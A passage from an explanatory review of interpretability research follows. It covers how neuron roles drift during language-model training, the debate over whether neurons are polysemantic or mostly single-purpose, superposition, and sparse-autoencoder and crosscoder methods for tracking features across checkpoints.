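The prediction about the learning rate could not be tested, because OpenCoder's developers changed the mix of training data at the same time as they lowered the rate. On the short branch where they did this, change slowed for all 169 constructs. In 7 of the 23 series that Wilam could compare, the loss also fell below the level at which it had seemed to stop, by more than the measurement noise. A lower learning rate should have this effect if jitter had been keeping the loss above its minimum, but better data might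 have it too.

New learning may also have displaced old carriers, because the model was still improving and other functions could have taken over neurons that a construct had been using. The share of neurons in no carrier set fell from 23% to 11% during training, and constructs lost slightly more carriers when the other constructs' responses were growing (rank correlation 0.09). But carriers did not leave faster from layers that were filling up faster, and the neurons that belonged to many sets changed least, whereas competition should make them change most. The test covers only Python constructs, however, and most of what the model was learning lay outside them.

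Neuroscientists have also considered displacement. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* cites work by Devalle and colleagues suggesting that drift is unavoidable if the brain keeps storing new memories in the same connections. When Driscoll and colleagues taught their mice additional associations, the same neurons took part, but the old representations did not change much faster.

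Wilam finds the most support for the idea that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and that training moves among them. This would explain why a construct can still be read from the network while the neurons carrying it change, and why neurons that leave a set often return. He reports no evidence against the idea, but it is hard to contradict, because whenever behaviour stays the same and the neurons behind it change, there must be at least two ways to implement that behaviour. The idea also doesn't explain what causes the movement. Wilam regards gradient noise and equivalent implementations as the same explanation at two levels.

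Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so it could move them even where the gradient is zero. The OpenCoder release does not report its weight decay setting, but Wilam calculates that the usual default would account for only a small part of the measured movement. The matrices also grew, which is the opposite of what weight decay does. He does not rule out a minor contribution. He also found no support for the idea that a neuron's meaning gradually expands to include related constructs.

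### An experiment with two learning-rate schedules

To separate these causes, Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. Because both runs would use the same data, a change in the data mix could not explain a difference between them in how fast the carrier sets change, as it might in OpenCoder. Saving checkpoints from the start of training would also show how the sets form.

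If neurons changed more slowly as the learning rate decayed, that would not be enough to show that noise causes the change. The learning rate scales every update, including those that teach the model something new, so displacement by new learning would slow too. *Stability through plasticity* describes the same difficulty in the brain, where drift and learning may share one mechanism. It separates the two in a mathematical model by letting the weights diffuse only in directions that do not affect the output.

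Comparing the two runs would be more informative at points where the model had learned equally much, for instance where its loss on held-out text was the same and was falling equally fast per step. If the carrier sets changed faster in the run with the higher learning rate at those points, noise would be the better explanation. Similar speeds would favour displacement. A third run could continue from a late checkpoint at the same constant learning rate, but on text that the model already predicts as well as it can. Displacement should nearly stop because there would be little left to learn, while drift caused by gradient noise should continue.

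## Neurons with several meanings and the dispute over how common they are

A carrier set lists the neurons that respond most to one construct and leaves out their other responses. If a neuron responds to several things, its trajectory mixes the development of all those responses, and one label can describe only part of it. Much of the field came to believe that most neurons in language models respond to several things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence and that most neurons have one main function.

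### What a second meaning does to a trajectory

A hypothetical neuron responds only to closing brackets and French text. Closing brackets make up 10% of the tokens in the sample, and French makes up 5%. The table shows the neuron's activation at an early checkpoint and two possibilities for its activation later in training.

| Checkpoint | On brackets | On French | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
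| Early | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Late, case 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| Late, case 2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.22 |

In case 1 the average goes from

$$0.10 \times 2.0 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.22 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.10 \times 2.0 + 0.05 \times 3.2 = 0.36$$

This is a rise of 64%, although the response to brackets has not changed. The activation profiles at the two checkpoints correlate at 0.73, which suggests a moderate change everywhere, but one response is constant and the other has grown eightfold. Labelling the neuron by the text that activates it most is even more misleading, because the label would change from "closing brackets" to "French", as if the neuron had swapped one role for the other.

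In case 2 the average doesn't move, but the response to brackets has halved and the response to French is six times as strong.

Separate curves for brackets and French would avoid these mistakes, and Wilam's construct profiles are curves of this kind. But researchers can only draw a separate curve for a meaning they already know about. In a sample of Python files, the neuron in case 1 would look stable.

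### The evidence for mixed neurons

The standard example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it in 2020 as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. But it might respond to some property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, explains that researchers can test this by generating many images that strongly activate the neuron and checking whether other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, appear. According to the article, researchers who ran experiments like this on such neurons found only cats and cars.

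The best-known figure for language models comes from an automated labelling project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. A language model then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the explanation's score reflected how well the predictions followed the real activations. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. He also cites a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

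Anthropic later learned features from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and 82% of them had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron.

The 1.7% and the 82% measure different things, and neither directly counts neurons with several meanings. A neuron with a single meaning gets a low score if GPT-4 describes it badly. And a feature can lack a matching neuron even if every neuron has a single meaning. If twenty neurons each responded to a different twentieth of the cases in which a rare feature is active, each would correlate with the feature at only about 0.22. The Claude 3 Sonnet result is good evidence that features are not simply individual neurons, but it doesn't show whether the neurons have several meanings.

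An earlier paper, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), also found evidence that neurons differ by layer. It trained classifiers to recognise a concept from a limited number of neurons, sometimes only one. Early layers represented many concepts through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to single concepts.

### Superposition as an explanation

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) asks why some neurons correspond cleanly to concepts and others don't. Its toy models have to pass a list of inputs $x$ through a smaller number of hidden values and then rebuild it:

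$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \max(0,\; W^\top h + b)$$

A network with fewer hidden values than inputs keeps the most important inputs and drops the rest when many inputs are active at the same time. If inputs are rarely active, it gives them overlapping directions and keeps more of them than it has hidden values.

An example with five concepts in two dimensions shows why this works. Their directions are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon, with dog at 0 degrees, apple at 72 and heart at 144. If only dog is active, reading out each concept gives the cosine of its angle to dog, which is 1 for dog itself, 0.31 for its two neighbors (including apple) and -0.81 for the other two (including heart). Adding an offset of -0.31 and then applying the $\max$ turns every readout except dog's into zero. So when only one of the five concepts is active, the network can tell which one it is from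 two numbers.

The scheme fails when two concepts occur together. If dog and heart are both active, the readouts are 0.19 for each and 0.62 for apple, which lies between them. After the offset, only apple is left. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explanation for general readers, uses the same example, in which the network mistakes a dog and a heart for an apple.

How much harm this does depends on how often concepts are active on the same input. If each of the five concepts is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only 2% of the inputs with at least one active concept have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, the figure is 84%. Most concepts in language are rare, so a language model might gain a lot from overlapping directions and lose little.

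Each of the two hidden values in the pentagon is polysemantic. The one along the dog direction takes the values 1, 0.31, -0.81, -0.81 and 0.31 for the five concepts, so it responds to all of them. The grouping is arbitrary, since the concepts could trade places without any loss. If real neurons work like this, we can't infer anything about two concepts from the fact that they share a neuron.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise: concepts whose directions are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons, concepts represented non-linearly, and combinations that don't correspond to separate concepts. As an example of the first, two neurons can represent two concepts along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. There are no more concepts than neurons and the concepts don't interfere,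 yet each neuron responds to both concepts.

### The case against arbitrary mixtures

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026 and calls it a working hypothesis. He describes superposition as a separate learning principle, in which a network that has run out of neurons starts to group unrelated things because they rarely occur together. He thinks that networks only group related things. In his view, a neuron that looks mixed has usually spread from its original function to neighbouring cases during training, much as a tree branch puts out smaller branches. He calls this recursive generalization, and Wilam calls it branching for short.

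Cammarata begins with the cat-and-car neuron. When he looked at the familiar images again, he almost immediately saw a V shape in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables to the things that activate it and a snail's shell to the things that don't. These observations go against the earlier claim that such neurons respond only to cats and cars.

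But Cammarata qualified his reinterpretation on 30 October. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the revised essay describes the neuron as still detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. That is a weaker claim than calling it a V detector. One could distinguish the two claims by comparing the neuron's response to a cat's face with its response to an equally sharp V that belongs to neither a cat nor a car. If the cat's face activates it far more, the neuron prefers two kinds of object, and their shared V shape explains why it responds to both.

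The 2020 paper showed a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as though the network were storing the car information there for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but he puts the share in the retrained network at 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. This is better evidence than the V shape because superposition predicts instead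 that neurons in a smaller network should mix more unrelated things.

It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, and a network of its size may have enough neurons to represent most of the concepts it needs separately. A language model must handle nearly every subject people write about, so it is more likely to use one neuron for several concepts.

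### The audits of Qwen3-32B and GPT-2 XL

For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%.

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In models with gated neurons, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a negative activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream with its direction reversed. It therefore makes sense to treat the two signs separately, but this also makes single functions look more common. A neuron that responds to Colorado with positive values and to recipes with negative ones would count as two poles with one function each. If 90% of poles have one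 main function and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have two such poles, and many of those neurons could have two different functions.

The distinction between a neuron's positive and negative activations also matters when we follow it through training, because the two can cancel out in an average. A neuron that takes the value 2 on one tenth of the tokens, -2 on another tenth and 0 on the rest has an average of zero, just like a neuron that does nothing.

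The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL. Using current AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

How many jobs a neuron has depends on several choices, which Cammarata discusses in a footnote. The most important is how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says such weak responses usually add related meanings, not arbitrary ones. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. At the early checkpoint, the bracket neuron's response to French is a fifth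 of its response to brackets, so it has one job if activations below half the maximum are ignored and two if only those below a tenth are ignored.

Tools can also make a neuron with one meaning appear to have several. Some activations of the Titanic neuron seemed unrelated to ships because the tool's interpretation was based only on the preceding text, when often the neuron was predicting the word "boat". *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes a similar case from a frontier language model. One neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

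Examples like these show that a mixture can have a hidden theme, but a determined observer can find a theme in many collections of text. To interpret the audit, one would also want to know how often the same judge finds one main job in random mixtures of neurons. Goodfire's technical companion to the essay does include random directions as a baseline for its own measure.

### The companion paper

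That companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and how later ones use its output, and then grouped these patterns into modes. They mostly set aside whether the texts that activate a neuron are about the same thing. A mode is roughly one computational function, and texts that look unrelated can belong to the same one.

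Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Tigges and colleagues also report that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts to zero on each pass raises the loss by only 2.9%. Neurons therefore have most of their influence when they are strongly active, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd.

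AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict activations. It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also replaced a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison passages were random text. Random text rarely contains anything close to what a neuron mainly responds to, so a description that covers only that could do well on the test. The replacement test is more demanding because the predictions have to be right token by token.

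### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata's essay concedes part of this. He writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on what one treats as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count separately. He doesn't think the answer matters much, and considers it more important why things share a neuron. The companion paper goes further and states that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Its use of modes is also the best available response to Nanda's complaint, because it replaces a judgement about whether two texts are similar with a measurement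 of how the network uses the neuron. For a researcher following neurons through training, though, what counts as one thing matters a great deal, because a neuron with one main job and three related ones may be easy to understand in the finished model even if it acquired them at four different points in training.

Others object to the comparison with 2023. *I Can See Everything* points out that the figures of 1.7% of neurons understood then and 90% now are not like for like. The 1.7% is based on how well a written explanation predicted the activations of whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, while the 90% is based on a judgement about how many jobs individual poles have in a much newer model. In the GPT-2 XL sample, the network is the same as in 2023 but the share rose from 1.7% to about 70%, so most of the apparent progress must come from better tools and a different standard rather than cleaner models.

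The audits are preliminary. Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University quoted by Head Topics, warns that the findings have not been peer reviewed. The companion paper's five authors all work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the idea that neural networks are understandable. IBTimes UK reports that the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February.

Some support has come from outside the company. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons output. Both researchers were at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme, and had no obvious reason to favour neurons, since researchers there had done much to popularise learned features. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct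 looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it activates both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output does the same thing in both cases, which is to contribute the name John, but an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention that name.

Shone and Dunlap count cases, each of which is one neuron on one input, so their result doesn't mean that only 1% of neurons are polysemantic. A neuron might contribute one concept in one context and a different concept in another without ever contributing both together.

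Even if every neuron were clean, a complete account of a large model might still be impossible. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that one can understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing, particularly when neurons act in combination. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the smallest share of neurons that could be kept on each token in 23 open models without raising the loss by more than 2.9%, the figure from the companion paper. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. Both shares are well above the 7.8% in Goodfire's model, where Tigges and colleagues left an always-active part of each layer untouched.

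The choice of text can also make a neuron appear to have only one meaning, because the sample may lack the text that would reveal a second, as the Python sample lacked French. This matters because one purpose of interpretability is to predict what a model will do in untested situations, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications.

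### Watching neurons branch

If Cammarata is right about how mixtures arise, checkpoints should show them forming. His main example is a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also detected "diy", and later still "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the last stage might well call the neuron polysemantic. He also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. He reports that they had expanded to detect related things, and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

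These cases show that branching occurs, but not how common it is, because measuring that would require choosing neurons without knowing how they developed.

The one outside test comes from OpenCoder. Wilam reasoned that if a neuron's meaning widens while its response to its first construct weakens, the neuron should leave that construct's carrier set as its response to related constructs rises. He examined neurons that left a carrier set between any of three pairs of neighbouring checkpoints in the first 84 billion tokens. For each neuron, he checked whether its response to another construct had risen between the same two checkpoints, and whether that construct was related to the one whose set it had left.

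Wilam concludes that this data does not support branching, although the first result seemed to. Neurons that left a construct moved to constructs sharing a token with it at 1.41, 1.56 and 1.77 times the chance level, but moved to constructs of the same grammatical family only at chance. Wilam found a possible cause in his prompts. Many of those with a "for" loop also contain "range", as in "for x in range(3)", while the matching prompts without a loop do not. Neurons that respond to "range" can therefore enter the carrier set of the "for" loop without responding to loops. When he restricted the analysis to pairs of constructs without such an imbalance, the ratios fell to 0.65, 0.79 and 0.86.

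I don't think this is a refutation. All 49 pairs of constructs that share a token also share it in the basic code shapes of the prompts, so these prompts cannot fully separate a related meaning from a shared token. The test also covers only neurons that leave a set, so it could miss neurons like the "iy" neuron, which acquired new responses without necessarily losing the old one. Such a neuron could stay in its first carrier set throughout.

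Carrier sets are poorly suited to detecting a general widening. Each set always holds 7,373 neurons, so the average number of sets per neuron can't change during training. Wilam also found that the overlap between two constructs' sets fell by more than the noise in 11,402 of 14,196 pairs and rose in 1,868. Neurons may have become more specialised, but overlap also falls when a fixed number of memberships spreads more evenly over the neurons. The share of neurons that belonged to no set shrank, which is consistent with such a spread.

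A better test would take a random sample of neuron poles in the final model, find every strong response of each pole, and trace these responses back through the checkpoints, using a cut-off relative to the pole's own strongest activation. Judges who don't know when each response appeared could then rate how closely related the responses are within each pole and between different poles. A later response should be much more closely related to the earlier one in its own pole than to those in other poles if branching is the usual cause of mixtures, but not if superposition is.

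### What each view implies for a trajectory

If most neurons with several meanings combine concepts arbitrarily, following one of them through training does not show how any single concept develops. The neuron's average activation is a weighted sum of its responses to unrelated concepts, and a change in one response gives no information about the others. A researcher would do better to follow each concept as a direction that may involve many neurons.

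If most mixtures come from branching, it is still reasonable to follow the neuron, because its later responses grow out of its earlier ones. However, its label has to change during training. "Detects iy" is right at one stage, incomplete at the next and badly misleading once the neuron responds to "do it yourself". Researchers would not find this problem by sampling text that contains "iy", because the sample would not include the new phrase.

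The cut-offs that make neurons look clean can also hide the beginning of a branch, because new responses probably start out weak. The evidence that weak activations matter little comes from finished models, where ignoring them raises the loss only slightly. In a model that is still training, weak activations may show what a neuron will later respond to. If activations below half the maximum are ignored, the bracket neuron appears to respond only to brackets at the early checkpoint, and its later response to French would seem to arise suddenly.

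A label can sometimes hold for longer than this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in finetuned models with the same neuron in the base model and found that finetuning reuses functions from pretraining. But finetuning is usually short and starts from a model whose neurons already have their roles, so the finding may not apply to two distant checkpoints in pretraining.

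Describing both poles of every neuron in OpenCoder-1.5B at all 35 checkpoints would take about 10.3 million descriptions. Many would be redundant, and two descriptions written separately can differ in wording even when the neuron has not changed. It would take less work to keep each description until it stops predicting the neuron's activations, and only then write a new one. The test has to start from the neuron's strong activations, not from text that fits the description. In case 1 of the bracket example, brackets activate the neuron at the late checkpoint exactly as before, so "closing brackets" would pass a test on text with brackets. But brackets now make up only two thirds of the tokens on which the neuron is strongly active, down from all of them.

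## Dictionary features that keep one identity across checkpoints

Researchers have to find a concept's direction, which may involve many neurons, before they can follow it through training. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs activations from a few active features at a time. Interest in SAEs grew out of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons. If this is right, a list of the layer's neurons can't serve as a list of its concepts, but a longer list of directions might.

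### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Let $x$ be a vector of activations, for instance the residual stream at one token. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, an offset $b_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. The SAE computes each feature's activation and adds up the decoder directions of the active features, plus a constant vector $d_0$:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = d_0 + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

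Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this form and fixes the length of every $d_i$ at 1. Without that restriction, an SAE could halve all its activations and double the length of all its decoder directions, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

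The penalty pulls features away from the neuron axes. Suppose two neurons often take the values 3 and 4 together. Two features aligned with the neurons can reconstruct $(3, 4)$ with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. One feature along $(0.6, 0.8)$ can do it with an activation of 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. If the combination is common enough, giving it its own feature lowers the SAE's total penalty. If the two neurons vary independently, features aligned with the neurons give a lower penalty.

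The features have no natural order, for the same reason that neuron numbering is meaningless between separately trained networks. Training a new SAE from scratch at each checkpoint therefore makes the identity problem worse. Neuron 57 is the same unit throughout a run, but feature 57 at step 10,000 has no connection to feature 57 at step 20,000. Researchers can try to match features afterwards, but SAEs with different random seeds learn partly different features even from the same activations, so a feature without a match may not mean that the network has changed. Researchers have instead used three methods to link features across checkpoints while training the dictionary.

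### Starting each SAE from the previous one

With their method, SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues train an ordinary SAE on the first checkpoint, then start each later checkpoint's SAE from the finished weights of the previous one. In their main experiment, on layer 4 of Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and most of the later ones on 15 million.

Xu and colleagues justify the warm start with a continuity argument. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, and the activations change by at most $L$ times any change in the weights, then one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves an activation vector by at most $\eta L G$. But the late checkpoints they used are 5,000 steps apart, so the bound between them is 5,000 times as large. They acknowledge that real checkpoints fall short of the ideal.

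They define the trajectory of feature $i$ as the sequence of its decoder directions,

$$\big(d_i[1],\; d_i[2],\; \dots,\; d_i[T]\big)$$

and call a feature formed once it has acquired a stable meaning that it keeps until the final checkpoint. They judged meaning by reading the texts that activated a feature most. Under this definition nobody can tell that a feature has formed until training is over.

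Features in a sample of 256 followed three patterns. Some kept one meaning throughout training, usually a single token such as "century". An untrained network already passes along the identity of each token, so an SAE can find such features at step 0. Other features began as noise and gradually came to respond to related tokens. The rest moved from one meaning to another. For example, a feature for the word "firm" responded at first to both "a firm threat" and "the US firm", but by the end of training it responded only to the word's company sense. The warm start therefore fixes a feature's index but not its role, so a feature can change meaning during training just as a neuron can.

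To see whether features form suddenly, Xu and colleagues took the 25 or so tokens that activate a feature most at the end of training and tracked the network's activations on those tokens across the checkpoints. They measured progress as the average cosine similarity among these activations minus the average among activations on random tokens. This measure rose smoothly for most features that represent a concept rather than a single token, and it was high from the start for single-token features.

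In their most surprising result, the decoder directions of formed features kept drifting after the features' meaning had stabilised, and settled only late in training. A neuron that reads the residual stream through fixed input weights will respond less to a concept whose direction turns away from those weights. This could cause some of the turnover in carrier sets without any change in the carriers' own weights.

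Part of the evidence for this drift is a set of curves showing each direction's cosine similarity to its final direction. The curves stay low or level at first, then rise quickly and flatten out near 1. Every such curve ends at 1 because its last point compares the final direction with itself. A direction that changed slowly, with no tendency toward any particular result, would also get closer to its own endpoint, so the curves show when directions moved but don't establish that they were moving toward a particular target.

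### Continuity from the warm start

A warm start can make features look more persistent than they are in the network. Each later SAE starts from the previous SAE's solution and trains briefly, so it may keep a feature that a fresh SAE would not have found. Early features may also fill the dictionary and leave no room for new ones. Xu and colleagues tested this last possibility by running the procedure backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and the general course of formation and alignment stayed the same. They also trained a fresh SAE on the final checkpoint, and its loss, explained variance and number of active features were similar to those of the tracked SAE.

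Neither check is conclusive. The backward run also uses warm starts, so it tests the effect of checkpoint order but not of continuity. Two SAEs can also reconstruct equally well with different features. The drift needs a check too, since further training could rotate an SAE's decoder directions even if the network didn't change. One could continue training an SAE on another 15 million tokens from the same checkpoint and measure how far its features rotate. Only drift beyond that amount would be due to changes in the network, just as turnover in Wilam's data counts only if it exceeds the difference between two draws of prompts.

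Xu and colleagues write that features from the first checkpoints cannot be followed consistently, because activations merge during the phase of rapid change and an SAE learns only some of the many possible features. In one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which made tracking across that period unreliable. They present SAE-Track as a tool for studying general dynamics and do not claim strict identity for each feature.

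### Sharing one index across checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the chain of SAEs by training a single dictionary on all checkpoints at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare layers and models. For each token, the crosscoder combines the activations $x^t$ from every checkpoint $t$ into one set of feature activations, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own decoder directions:

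$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E^t x^t + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^t = d_0^t + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^t$$

In its basic form the loss is

$$\sum_t \|x^t - \hat{x}^t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i^t\|$$

The penalty now includes the length of the decoder direction, called the decoder norm. A feature that does not help to rebuild the activations at some checkpoint costs less if its decoder norm there is near zero, so the norm indicates how strongly the feature is present. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

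$$\frac{\|d_i^{2}\|}{\|d_i^{1}\| + \|d_i^{2}\|}$$

A feature with a decoder norm of 0.3 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second has a relative norm of $0.9/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.75$. A relative norm of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong at both checkpoints, 0 means it exists only at the first, and 1 means it exists only at the second.

The penalty can push this number to an extreme. Suppose a concept has a true strength of 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a late one, and that its feature has an activation of 1 whenever the concept occurs. At a checkpoint where the strength is $s$, the crosscoder chooses the norm $n$ that minimises

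$$(s - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

which gives $n = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the norms are 0 and 0.8. The relative norm is therefore 1, and the feature looks as if it did not exist at the early checkpoint, although the true value is $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. Minder and colleagues described sparsity artefacts in crosscoders in 2025, in work that compared base models with their chat-tuned versions.

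*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) replaces $f_i\|d_i^t\|$ in the penalty with its hyperbolic tangent and adds a further penalty for features that are active often. The hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, so a strong contribution is penalized hardly more than a moderate one. In the example, the late norm would shrink only to about 0.90, but the early norm would still go to zero, because for small values the function rises just as steeply as the original penalty. Freezing the feature activations after training and refitting each checkpoint's decoder without a penalty would correct the shrinkage more fully, and in this example recovers norms of 0.2 and 1.

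Ge and colleagues also tested the decoder norms with linear probes. At each checkpoint, they trained probes to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether a crosscoder feature was active. Across checkpoints, a feature's probe error and its decoder norm had an average correlation of -0.867, so the norm was generally low when probe error was high. This is good evidence that the norms reflect something real in the network. But most features go from absent to strong during training, and that change alone would produce a strong negative correlation, even if the crosscoder gave features a norm of zero while they were still weak.

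### When features form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each model they used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from later in training. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features for a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

The features fell into two main groups. One was present in the untrained network, weakened abruptly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The other began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later points, some features quickly and others gradually. Ge and colleagues found the same division in two copies of Pythia-160M with other random seeds, with a different text collection, and with only 16 checkpoints. A GPT-2 model also had features rising around step 1,000, although its initial features seemed to peak later. Ge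 and colleagues attribute the later peak to GPT-2's position vectors, which make up most of the activations early in training. Because the crosscoder scales every checkpoint's activations to the same average size, other features look small at that stage.

Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) are from step 1,000 or later. The features' directions kept turning gradually, in agreement with Xu and colleagues, but at the end they still resembled the directions from just after step 1,000. Directions from before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence that the features changed, because their decoder norms were close to zero before they formed, and the direction of a vector that is almost zero is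 largely arbitrary.

More complex features tended to form later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites diverse contexts. The ratings correlated with the time of peak strength at $r = 0.309$, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak time. The order is clearer for particular kinds of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to whatever follows a particular token arose at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Most induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that are active throughout a specific kind of context.

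The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when hardly any new features form. Ge and colleagues propose that the model is then learning simple statistics about how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow which. The model's predictions quickly came to match both sets of frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value possible with these statistics alone. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the rest of training the feature learning phase.

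They looked for the second phase in the geometry of the features too. With $\hat d_i$ for the decoder direction scaled to length 1, each feature's share of the available dimensions is

$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1, while two equal features with the same direction have half each. The total of these shares first fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the 768 dimensions in the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues infer that the initial features were compressed to make room for new ones. The total depends on the size of the dictionary, so how it changes over training is more informative than its level.

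Crosscoder features can also be linked to the model's behaviour. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the choice of verb. Features for plural nouns came first in training. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, came later, and the largest contributor alternated among them. Removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's verb agreement, and keeping only those features restored most of it. On another task, where the model had to work out who receives an object, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

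### What a shared index can hide

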